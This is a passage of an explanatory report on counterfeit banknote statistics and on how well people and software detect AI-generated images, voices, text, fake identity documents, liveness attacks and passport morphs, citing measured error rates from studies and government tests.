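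Few others who need to prove that something is genuine can redesign it and withdraw the old version, as a banknote issuer can. A government can redesign its passports and wait for the old ones to expire. But an insurance customer can't make a real dent harder to imitate, and nobody can replace all existing genuine photographs with ones that are harder to fake.

A redesign also protects a note for only a limited time. Canada's colour notes held off forgers for about 20 years, and its foil patch did so for about ten. Quercioli and Smith wrote that counterfeiting forces the United States to redesign its currency every seven to ten years. Canada's next $20 note is due in early 2027, with new $5, $50 and $100 notes to follow, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025*.

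### The counts for 2025

Central banks withdrew about 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before, according to the European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 per million genuine notes, one of the lowest rates since the launch of the euro. The rate was 18 in 2024, the trade publication Currency News reported. Most of the fakes had no security features or only very poor imitations of them.

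By contrast, British counterfeits doubled from 99,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025, with fake £20 notes accounting for nearly all of the increase. The rise began from the lowest count in more than 30 years, according to the retailers' association Bira (2026). In 2012 the count was 747,000. Even after the rise, fewer than one note in 24,390 (about 41 per million) was fake, according to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*.

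Counterfeiting also rose sharply in Canada. The rate had fallen to 7 fakes per million notes by 2021, according to the police magazine *Blue Line*, and was still only 9 in 2024, according to the Bank of Canada's *Currency*. In 2025 the number of fakes passed rose by 88%, to 42,204. That is roughly 14 per million based on about three billion notes in circulation, or about 17 if the Bank's 2024 rate is scaled up by 88%. Both figures are well below the Bank's ceiling of 30 and are a small fraction of the 2004 rate.

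The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* also record how forgers printed the notes. Offset printing, the traditional industrial method, had almost vanished from the Canadian figures by 2014, but it has since returned:

| Year | Passed | Seized | Passed as a share of both | Share of both printed by offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 62,418 | 13,960 | 82% | under 1% |
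| 2019 | 33,732 | 10,198 | 77% | 26% |
| 2022 | 15,332 | 53,630 | 22% | 79% |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 46,988 | 32% | 72% |
| 2025 | 42,204 | 154,622 | 21% | 62% |

This looks like the American trend in reverse. In 2007 the RCMP described offset printing as expensive and highly skilled work that could produce large quantities. As offset printing came back, police seized a much larger share of the fakes before they reached the public. That fits the idea that the size of print runs, as well as the quality of the notes, affects how many fakes police intercept. A few big seizures can distort any one year, though, and counterfeiters still use cheap printing. The number of inkjet fakes rose about sevenfold in 2025, to 67,678.

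People who see counterfeit notes disagree about how good they are. In December 2025, Michel Rochette of the Retail Council of Canada said that even a trained eye could hardly detect the latest fakes (CFJC Today, *Significant increase in the circulation of counterfeit bills in retail stores*, 2025). The same month, police in St. Thomas, Ontario, warned that fakes might look genuine at first glance but often lacked raised ink and other standard features (CCentral, *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend*, 2026). Both could be right, since a cashier with a queue of customers may only glance at a note.

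The European Central Bank and the Bank of England don't mention AI in their accounts of the 2025 figures. The closest thing to an official explanation of the rise in Canada came from Robin Percival, an RCMP spokesperson, who told CCentral that several countries had linked increases to "improved printing technologies and evolving methods used by counterfeiters". Percival didn't mention AI either, and said the increase seemed to be continuing in 2026.

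These statements don't mention AI, but that is weak evidence about its role. The RCMP classifies fakes by printer type, so its tables wouldn't show whether a forger had used AI to prepare the image. The differences between currencies are more informative. Forgers in Canada, Britain and the euro area all had access to the same image generators in 2025, yet euro counterfeits fell while Canadian and British ones roughly doubled. AI may have helped some forgers, but its availability can't by itself explain both trends.

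### What the counts leave out

A count of fakes includes only those that somebody found. When a central bank reports that most of them were easy to spot, that is partly because easy fakes are more likely to be found. In Britain, crude fakes may not be badly undercounted, because most notes go back through sorting machines, which find the great majority of counterfeits, often after a single use. But the total would leave out any fake that also got past the machines. Quercioli and Smith mention one fake $100 note, the Supernote, that ordinary banks can't detect.

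A passed counterfeit may circulate for a long time before anyone notices it, so a year's count can include forgeries from earlier years. Seizures better reflect current production, but they jump whenever police raid a large workshop. In Britain in 2019, bulk seizures removed 536,000 counterfeit notes before they entered circulation, up from 7,000 the year before.

The usual rate per million has a further weakness, because it divides the fakes found by all the notes in existence, including those people keep at home. The number of Bank of England notes rose by 62% between 2014 and 2026, while the Bank reported a general move to electronic payments. If half of all notes are kept at home, the rate among those that change hands is about double the published figure. Mitchell, in *2025 Summarised*, reports that the counterfeit specialist Duncan Reid has called the measure flawed and proposed one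 based on the notes people use in transactions.

The choice of measure can change which note looks most at risk. Quercioli and Smith found that the $100 was clearly the most counterfeited note per transaction. Americans often describe the $20 as their most counterfeited note, but it changes hands more often than the $100.

Falling cash use affects the number of fakes as well as the rate, because it gives forgers fewer chances to spend them. Banknote counts also can't show what forgers turn to instead. In 2007 the RCMP thought counterfeiters might apply their skills to identity documents, visas and passports. A man police investigated in Vancouver that year was already forging cheques, bus passes and passports as well as banknotes.

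## Controlled tests: people and software judging images, video, speech and text

Unlike the banknote counts, controlled tests also record the fakes that people miss and the genuine items they wrongly reject.

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies of people judging AI-made images, video, speech and text. Average accuracy was 55.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), which summarises that work, reports that fake videos were harder to recognise than genuine ones. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main reason people do badly. The same paper describes an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which viewers of fake political videos did only slightly better than chance, even with warnings or incentives.

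### Pictures and video

Still images have become harder to judge. Das, in an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that American adults recognise pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy in a web quiz of 165 people, who spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image and improved little when they retook it. However, Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the result applies to good fakes rather than typical ones.

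How well people detect AI images depends heavily on which images they see. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. But accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, and a forger can choose one that is hard to detect. Accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%, so most people who judged the hardest one thought it was fake.

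If one image in 100 were fake, only about 3% of the images that people flagged at those average rates would be fakes.

People did much better in a recent test of video. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* compared viewers with automated detectors on five-second clips. The viewers' average area under the ROC curve was 0.93, compared with 0.69 for one of the stronger detectors. When viewers called a clip fake, they were right 99% of the time, but they missed 29% of the fakes. The reason they did so much better than people in earlier studies is unclear. The earlier videos also showed moving faces, which give a generator more chances to make a visible mistake, so motion alone doesn't explain the difference.

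Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces either. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Each person saw fakes from only one generator. Before any training, people judging one picture at a time were correct about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, and about 78% with GPT-5, the newest.

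The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5 and another recent generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, tend to make faces look too polished, which people notice without help. StyleGAN's mistakes are more often small flaws in skin, hair or earrings. The choice of real photographs may also have contributed. They all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection that StyleGAN's developers had used to train it. StyleGAN's fakes therefore resemble those photographs in framing and style, while GPT-5's need not. Some participants may have been telling two styles of portrait apart, and they might do worse if the real pictures were polished studio portraits.

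### Can people learn to spot fake faces?

Untrained people can do worse than chance at telling AI faces from real ones because they look for the wrong things. Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that AI faces tend to be unusually average: more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive and memorable. People often assume that an odd-looking face is fake, but real faces are more likely to look odd. In 2023, the team found that the most confident people made the most errors.

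Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are only a little better than others at spotting AI-generated ones. In a study reported in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, they were right 57% of the time, about 7% better than other motivated participants. Their accuracy improved when the researchers combined the answers of small groups.

Training produced much larger gains in one recent study. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues trained 45 people. The participants learned which faces were real and which were AI-made, and rated them on six qualities, such as symmetry and memorability. They had to work out for themselves how their ratings related to whether a face was real. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, the training consisted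 of six blocks of 96 tasks and took about an hour.

The researchers tested everyone before and after training, using faces that the training had not included. In one test, participants picked the AI face out of three. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, and every participant improved. Guessing would score 33%, so the starting accuracy was barely better than chance. These scores are hard to compare with those from tests that ask whether a single face is real or fake. If people's impressions of real and fake faces follow bell curves of equal width, the improvement is equivalent to going from about 55% to about 80% on single faces.

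The team ruled out practice alone as the explanation for this gain by running a separate control study in which people took the test twice without training. A Canadian laboratory replicated the result, and the training also worked online. However, all the fakes came from StyleGAN3. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel said the team still had to find out whether the training works for other generators and how to make its benefits last.

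Earlier training had mostly taught people to look for specific mistakes, with mixed results. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study with 184 participants, a short session left the trained group only 2.8 percentage points ahead of an untrained one and made people worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, pointing out common mistakes in generated faces and giving feedback helped super-recognisers and ordinary participants about equally. That training took five minutes, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

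Guo and colleagues' experiment helps to explain why the results vary. About half of their participants received general training, which covered mistakes made by all five generators. The rest learned only about the generator they would be tested on. These are the average scores for single images:

| Generator | General training: before → after | Training on that generator: before → after |
|---|---|---|
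| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

General training barely helped people judge faces generated by GPT-5, and it made people worse at judging those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. People in these two groups and the StyleGAN3 group also became more likely to call real photographs fake, probably because someone who has just learned a long list of possible flaws can find one in almost any photograph.

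Training on a single generator caused no significant increase in false alarms. But a bank clerk or newspaper editor who receives a suspicious portrait doesn't know which generator to prepare for, so the general-training column is probably the better guide to what a staff course would achieve. The experiment also had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice.

The gains seem to last. Five months later, 342 participants took the test again without seeing the training materials, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any condition. Part of this test reused pictures they had seen immediately after training, but results on new pictures were similar. The people who came back may have been more interested than those who didn't. New generators can also appear within five months and make a skill outdated even if people retain it.

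### Voices

Fake voices are at least as hard to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), when listeners compared a real voice with an AI copy of it, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time.

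The 80% figure matters more for fraud, because someone who phones a company pretending to be its director needs a voice that the staff will recognise. The staff may never wonder whether the voice is artificial, and if they do, they will probably decide it is real. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tended to label cloned voices as human, and some clones sounded more real to them than recordings of the person copied. The researchers used cheap tools that needed little skill and little recorded speech.

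Training has so far helped less with voices than with faces. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. The authors hope that better training will teach people to use the differences their brains already detect. That may be possible, since untrained people can also judge a face's symmetry accurately but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For now, staff who handle payments by phone would do better to call back on a number they already have.

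### Why detectors do worse outside the laboratory

Software can be extremely accurate on output from a generator it was trained on, as in Aczel and colleagues' experiment, but it is much less accurate on fakes found in circulation.

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built a test called *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that people had posted on social media or submitted to a detection service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Freely available detectors did much worse on it than on earlier benchmarks, with the area under the ROC curve falling by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors and detectors that the team had retrained on some of the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

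Guo and colleagues list several reasons for such drops. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and a new or updated generator may leave different ones. Websites and messaging apps compress images, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Cropping, resizing and screenshots can do further damage. People do these things to genuine pictures too, so a detector may also learn to treat harmless processing as a sign of a fake.

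A program that gives a whole picture a single score can miss an alteration to one part of a genuine photograph, because most of the image may still look as if it came from a camera. It can also wrongly flag a photograph whose owner used AI only to sharpen it, because signs of AI processing do not show that a picture is deceptive.

Combining people with software could help, because they make different mistakes, but not if people simply accept the software's answer. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* describes an experiment in which the combination improved accuracy, although the software's wrong answers also misled some participants.

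### Altered research images shown to experts

Professional checkers might do better than the public, particularly with images from their own field. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* with 24 researchers who had doctorates and more than five years' experience and were working as peer reviewers.

The team took 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. The others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. In April 2026 the team used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to produce an altered version of each image that looked like the original but appeared to show a different experimental result. In a real paper, such a change could make an ineffective drug seem to work.

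The experts were right 50.5% of the time. They flagged 38.5% of the altered images and the same share of the genuine ones, so a flag did not indicate whether an image was altered. The team also tested three commercial detectors designed mainly for general images. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.79, 0.73 and 0.49, so the weakest did no better than chance.

The test was hard because the team usually needed between five and ten attempts to produce a satisfactory image, and it discarded the failures. The results therefore don't show how often a first attempt would pass. They are more relevant to actual fraud, since a dishonest researcher can also submit only the best image. The team chose reviewers with no training in spotting fakes, to reflect ordinary peer review. The study used only two types of image, so it can't represent biomedical research as a whole.

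Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had earlier tested three free detectors, two of which Luo's team later used. The test included 48 blots generated entirely by ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones. The last column shows what the results would mean if one submitted blot in 100 were fake, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine blots flagged | Overall accuracy | Flags that would be right |
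|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 96% | 46% | 75% | 2.1% |
| Illuminarty | 71% | 58% | 56% | 1.2% |
| Hive Moderation | 19% | 12.5% | 53% | 1.5% |

Flagging blots at random would give 1% in the last column. A journal using the best of these tools would have to investigate about 48 blots for every fake it found, so most of the authors it questioned would be honest. Luo and colleagues likewise found no clearly usable threshold for the newer tools. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, who investigates research misconduct, is "very worried" about generative AI, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). Other experts told the magazine that detectors can help but have trouble keeping up.

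Luo and colleagues suggest that journals require the original, uncropped images, check the image files' metadata, and tell reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies. Requiring originals seems the most promising, because the author has to supply more material that agrees with the published figure. Missing metadata is weaker evidence, since ordinary software often removes it. The experts in the study already knew the biology and did no better than chance, although nobody had told them to focus on biological inconsistencies.

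### Text

The best detectors of AI-written text do much better than this. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one on texts spanning several genres, lengths and AI models. The commercial detectors all beat the free one, and the best, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing many AI texts.

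One likely reason for the difference is that copying doesn't degrade text. An image loses detail each time a website compresses it, but an essay pasted into an email keeps every word. A long essay also contains hundreds of word choices, each of which may provide a little evidence. Short passages provide less evidence, although Pangram performed well even on texts of 50 words or fewer.

Older detectors were far less reliable, and some were unfair. For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they flagged very few essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors tended to treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often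 use simple wording.

Rewording also defeated some older detectors. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) had a program paraphrase AI-written passages. The share that one detector caught fell from 70% to 5%, with false positives held at 1%. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, however, Pangram remained accurate on text processed by a tool that tries to make AI writing look human. New tools of this kind can appear at any time, so a detector that did well in 2025 may not do well in 2026.

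Krishna and colleagues also tested a defence in which the company that runs an AI model keeps a record of everything the model writes. A checker searches the record for a passage with a similar meaning, instead of judging style. This caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Like other record look-ups, it can't find text from a model whose owner keeps no record. A searchable store of everything people have asked an AI to write would also be a serious privacy risk.

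Even a perfect text detector would not settle most disputes. A student may have used AI to write the whole essay or only to correct the grammar, and a school may allow one but not the other. Garland's argument also implies that a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% across all students could have a much higher rate for the few who naturally write like an AI system.

### The cost of looking

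Few studies report both the cost of making a fake and the cost of checking for one, but some of the figures above allow a rough comparison. At Pavão's average of 7.3 seconds per image, a person would need about 20 hours to check 10,000 images, which would cost an employer about $300 at $15 an hour. If only one of the images were fake, the employer would spend that $300 looking for a single fake, and at 54% accuracy the person might well miss it.

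Luo's team needed at most about ten attempts for a typical image. Even if each attempt took ten minutes, a forger would spend less than two hours making an image good enough to mislead experts. Inspection by eye is therefore not worth the checker's effort when fakes are rare, unless each one causes a large loss.

Software makes each check far cheaper, but it can shift work to a later stage. The detectors Gosselin tested were free, but at the 1% rate used above, a journal would still face 48 investigations for every fake it caught. If each took an editor an hour, that would be more than a week's work. A lower false-positive rate would save the journal far more than a cheaper detector.

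### Conditions that a test leaves out

Participants in these experiments know that some items are fake, and often that about half are. People reading the news or answering the phone usually have no such warning. If they never consider whether a picture is real, their ability to spot a fake hardly matters. Guo and colleagues note that people normally see faces in social media feeds, messages and news stories, where context and time pressure can affect their judgement.

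Motivated forgers make detection harder still. Experimenters usually fix their set of fakes in advance, but a criminal can discard poor fakes, learn from failures and choose the victim. A scammer with a cloned voice can also invent an emergency so that the listener has no time to think.

But in practice, a checker can also do things that most experiments don't allow. An editor can ask who took a photograph, a journal can ask for the laboratory notebook, and an employee who hears the director's voice ordering an urgent transfer can hang up and call the director back.

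## Controlled tests: face and voice recognition and identity documents

A bank that opens accounts online can set its own tests for applicants. Many ask for a selfie and a photograph of an identity document, and use software to check both. Government laboratories have tested this kind of software on volunteers, genuine documents and staged attacks, so there are good figures for how often each part of the check fails.

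### Opening an account with a phone

Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*, described the usual steps to the US Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the GAO. The applicant enters a name, address and date of birth and photographs a driving licence or passport. The company running the check looks for alterations in the picture and compares the details with official records, such as a state's motor vehicle records. The applicant then takes a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on the document. Many systems also try to detect whether the selfie shows a live person or only a picture or mask. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the three core parts of a remote check.

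| Step | What a pass establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the document | The picture looks like a valid document | The phone photographed a real, unaltered document |
| Record look-up | A person with these details exists | Nobody else has the details |
| Selfie match | The two faces are similar enough | The document shows its rightful owner, and the selfie came from the camera |
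| Live-person check | The image looks like a real face in front of a lens | The phone passed on what its camera recorded |

The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry standard, uses "document liveness" to mean that the original physical document is present. Software has to infer this from the picture.

Passing one step can also prove very little if another step has failed. Suppose a fraudster has a fake licence with a stolen name and their own photograph. The selfie shows a live person whose face matches the licence, and official records confirm that the name and birth date are real. Only inspecting the document can expose the fraud. Stolen personal details are easy to get, and the GAO has urged agencies to assume that criminals already have them.

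### Attackers accepted and honest users refused

Testers report the share of attacks that a system accepts and the share of genuine users it refuses, which is its false-positive rate. The operator can lower either error rate by moving the system's threshold, but doing so raises the other.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) measured this trade-off for 82 programs from 45 developers, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. The table shows how one of the better programs, cyberlink-002, performed against an attack that NIST has not described publicly. The last two columns apply its error rates to a hypothetical million applications, 1,000 of them attacks.

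| Setting | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Attackers who get in | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13% | 1% | 130 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 1% | 20.7% | 10 | 206,793 |

The strict setting stops 120 more attackers but refuses nearly 197,000 more honest people, or about 1,640 for each extra attacker stopped. If a clerk on $15 an hour needed five minutes to sort out each refusal, stopping one more attacker would cost about $2,050. A bank might pay that to protect large accounts, but few other businesses would.

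No other program did better against this attack at the lenient setting, and the tenth best accepted 59% of the attacks. But four programs accepted none of the photographs held up to the camera while refusing 1% of genuine users.

### Fooling the camera and bypassing it

Holding up a photograph is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows the sensor something false, such as a print, a tablet or a silicone mask. The camera records the object along with the face, and the object can reveal the attack. NIST's photographs usually showed the edge of the print or tablet and the hands holding it. When the testers zoomed in until neither was visible, every program made more errors, which suggests that the programs had relied partly on those clues.

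An injection attack feeds false data into the system in place of what the camera records. It uses no paper, screen or mask that a checker could detect, so checkers who judge only the image must rely on content inspection, with its limits. Ngan and colleagues excluded injection attacks from their test, but warned that on personal devices a checker can't readily tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

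To defend against injection, a checker needs evidence that the data came from a real camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explores using the phone's motion sensors for this. A handheld phone moves slightly during a selfie, whereas an emulator on a desktop computer may report no movement or movement that doesn't fit. The motion readings come from the same device as the picture, though, so they help only if the attacker can't falsify both. The paper also states that its simulated attacks fall short of a full injection test.

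Standards bodies have begun to treat injection as a separate problem. According to the same paper, a European standard for identity checks now requires independent testing against injection, using methods from another standard, CEN/TS 18099. NIST has added provisions on deepfakes and injection to its rules for identity checks, according to the slides for its *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*. There are still far fewer published test results for injection than for masks and photographs.

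Voice checks have a similar weakness. A speaker-verification program compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A good clone reproduces the features that the program measures. The bank does not control the caller's microphone and receives only the sound, so a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call is close to an injection attack. The bank therefore needs a separate detector for synthetic speech, but Chandra and colleagues found that such detectors are much less reliable outside the laboratory.

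### Document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on commercial systems. In the first, it tested whether 12 systems could tell 1,000 genuine state identity cards from 1,000 fakes, photographed with several kinds of smartphone. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS didn't publish detailed results for this part. It recommended that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure in its guidelines.

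Seven systems took part in the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025. A DHS forensic laboratory that investigates document fraud supplied the fakes. Six of the seven systems fell short of the minimum standard because they accepted too many fakes, refused too many genuine documents, or did both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. DHS keeps the participants anonymous, but two vendors identified themselves, as reported in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

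| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents refused |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Incode | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Anonymous system no. 4 | more than 10% | more than 97% |

System no. 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of fakes, so a bank would have done better by reversing the system's answers. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes nearly half of the systems as no better than chance. Microblink is a vendor and did best in the contest, but the published error rates make this description plausible for at least some of the systems.

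Accounts of the test differ on which documents it included. Microblink mentions more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update names only Maryland and California. The difference matters because DHS found in the first round that accuracy depended on the issuing state as well as the phone used.

These are the only error rates that matter for a fraudster who has a stolen name and a licence showing their own face. Ten independent attempts would have about a 77% chance of at least one success against a system that accepts 13.8% of fakes, and about a 9% chance against one that accepts 0.9%. Attempts with the same card are unlikely to be independent, and a bank may report the first one. But a fraudster who would accept an account at any bank can look for the one with the weakest check, so the gap between vendors matters more than their average error rate.

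### Matching faces

Software that compares a selfie with the photograph on a document did much better. The 2025 test involved 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of the 16 systems met all of DHS's goals, and another five met its minimum standards. Paravision, whose system met all the goals, reported 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons between different people.

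The worst systems were unusable even here. Three failed to match more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. In the earlier round, one system matched no selfies to their documents. Most errors in that round occurred before any comparison, when the software tried to find and extract the face from the picture of the card.

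Random strangers are also an easy test. The median system made about 11 times as many false matches when the impostor and the victim came from the same demographic group as when they were paired at random. At that rate, a system that wrongly matches one random pair in 10,000 would wrongly match about one same-group pair in 900. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates on same-group pairs.

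In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, Arun Vemury, who advises DHS on biometrics, offered an explanation for why face matching is ahead of document and live-person checks. The government has tested face recognition independently for decades and given developers the results, but it hasn't done this to the same extent for the other two. He expects them to improve in the same way. Not every vendor takes part in this testing, however. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) examined five commercial services, two of which matched faces with software that NIST had not yet tested.

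### Checking for a live person

Passive live-person checks judge an ordinary selfie or video, while active ones ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. DHS tested 12 passive and six active systems in 2025. Eight of the passive systems met DHS's minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one stopped enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the active systems stopped enough attacks, and only two accepted enough genuine users.

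The best passive system, Paravision's, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Identy.io accepted no attacks, but it refused 6% of genuine users and took about 18 seconds. In the earlier round, one system accepted 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout, although the median system accepted 2%.

Active checks wrongly refuse older people more often. In the earlier round, the rates were 9% for users aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. Paravision, which sells a passive system, points out that DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems in 2025. A bank that adds a head-movement check to keep out attackers may therefore mostly inconvenience its older customers.

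Lighting matters too. Howard and colleagues, who included a DHS official, tested nine commercial passive systems on genuine users only. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three phone models. Some did so with help from staff, in either office light or near darkness, and all of them also used an app without help in good light. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users. The table gives the share refused on whichever phone did worst, for four of the nine systems:

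| System | Office light, with help | Good light, without help | Low light, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |

Seven of the nine systems kept refusals below 3% in office light. Only four did so when users had no help, and only system G did so in low light. The phone could matter as much as the lighting. In low light, system C refused 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

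A buyer who tried system C in a bright office would not have noticed this. Customers open accounts in kitchens and bedrooms, and a company whose system rejects many of them may loosen its threshold and let in more attackers.

### What a passport chip adds

Most modern passports contain a chip that holds the owner's name, birth date and photograph, which the issuing state has digitally signed. A phone with a short-range wireless reader can copy the data and signature, and the checker's software can then confirm that the state issued the data and that nobody has changed them. This check can't be done from a picture of a passport, however good, because the picture doesn't contain a valid signature.

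The signature doesn't prove that the chip is the original, since anyone who can read the signed data can copy it. Many chips therefore hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The reading device issues a live challenge to the document, rather than the person, by sending a random number. Only a chip with the right key can answer correctly.

Neither test shows who is holding the passport. The checker still has to compare the holder's face with the photograph and check the passport against a record of stolen and cancelled ones. The chip makes the face comparison easier by supplying the photograph as a digital file, so the software doesn't have to extract a face from a picture of a shiny card. But the selfie still comes from the applicant's phone, and an injection attack on it works the same way whether or not the document is genuine.

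Digital identity wallets apply the same idea to a phone. The issuer signs a credential, such as a mobile driving licence, and the phone uses its own secret key to show that the credential belongs on that device. EU law requires member states to offer residents a wallet by about the end of 2026, so adoption there is at an early stage. Cruz Cain reports that members of the US Congress introduced a bill in January 2026 to help states build secure identity systems and to encourage mobile driving licences. American driving licences generally have no passport-style chip, and banks that want to serve everyone will probably have to accept photographs of cards for years.

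Someone also has to check a person's identity before issuing a wallet credential. If that check relies on a photographed card and a selfie, a fraudster who gets past it once receives a credential with a valid signature.

### Two people, one passport

Passports have the same weakness at the point of issue. A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces and resembles each of the people in it. If an applicant submits a morph and the passport office accepts it, the state signs the blended picture, and two people can use one passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Reading the chip can't expose the fraud, because every signature on the chip is valid.

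Ngan told a European workshop in 2026 that even the most accurate face-matching programs were still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, leading developers had greatly reduced how often their programs failed to recognise genuine users, but had made little or no progress against morphs. Matching programs have to tolerate changes in age, lighting and hairstyle, and a good morph may differ from each contributor's face by no more than these changes.

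Some specialised detectors examine a single photograph for traces of blending. They can do well on morphs made with software they have trained on, but Ngan and Grother found that their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of morph is often very poor. Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one of the person presenting it, such as a picture taken at a border gate, and their accuracy varies much less between kinds of morph. A passport office that receives a first application by post has no trusted photograph to compare, so it often has only the less reliable method while it could still prevent the fraud.

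One of the best comparison-based detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. If one photograph in 1,000 were a morph, about 7% of the photographs it flagged would actually be morphs. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing evaluation, ranks detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which is more realistic for an office that handles thousands of applications a day. Ngan and Grother wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how common morphs were, and that the known cases had been found through ordinary border and immigration work. Ngan suggested running comparison-based detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would also produce the first good estimates of how common morphs are.

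Taking the photograph at the passport office would prevent most of this, because the applicant could not submit a blended one. Checking a second biometric can also help. Ngan mentioned Singapore's Changi Airport, which uses more than one, so a traveller who resembles the passport photograph must still pass another test.

### Fraud in a working system

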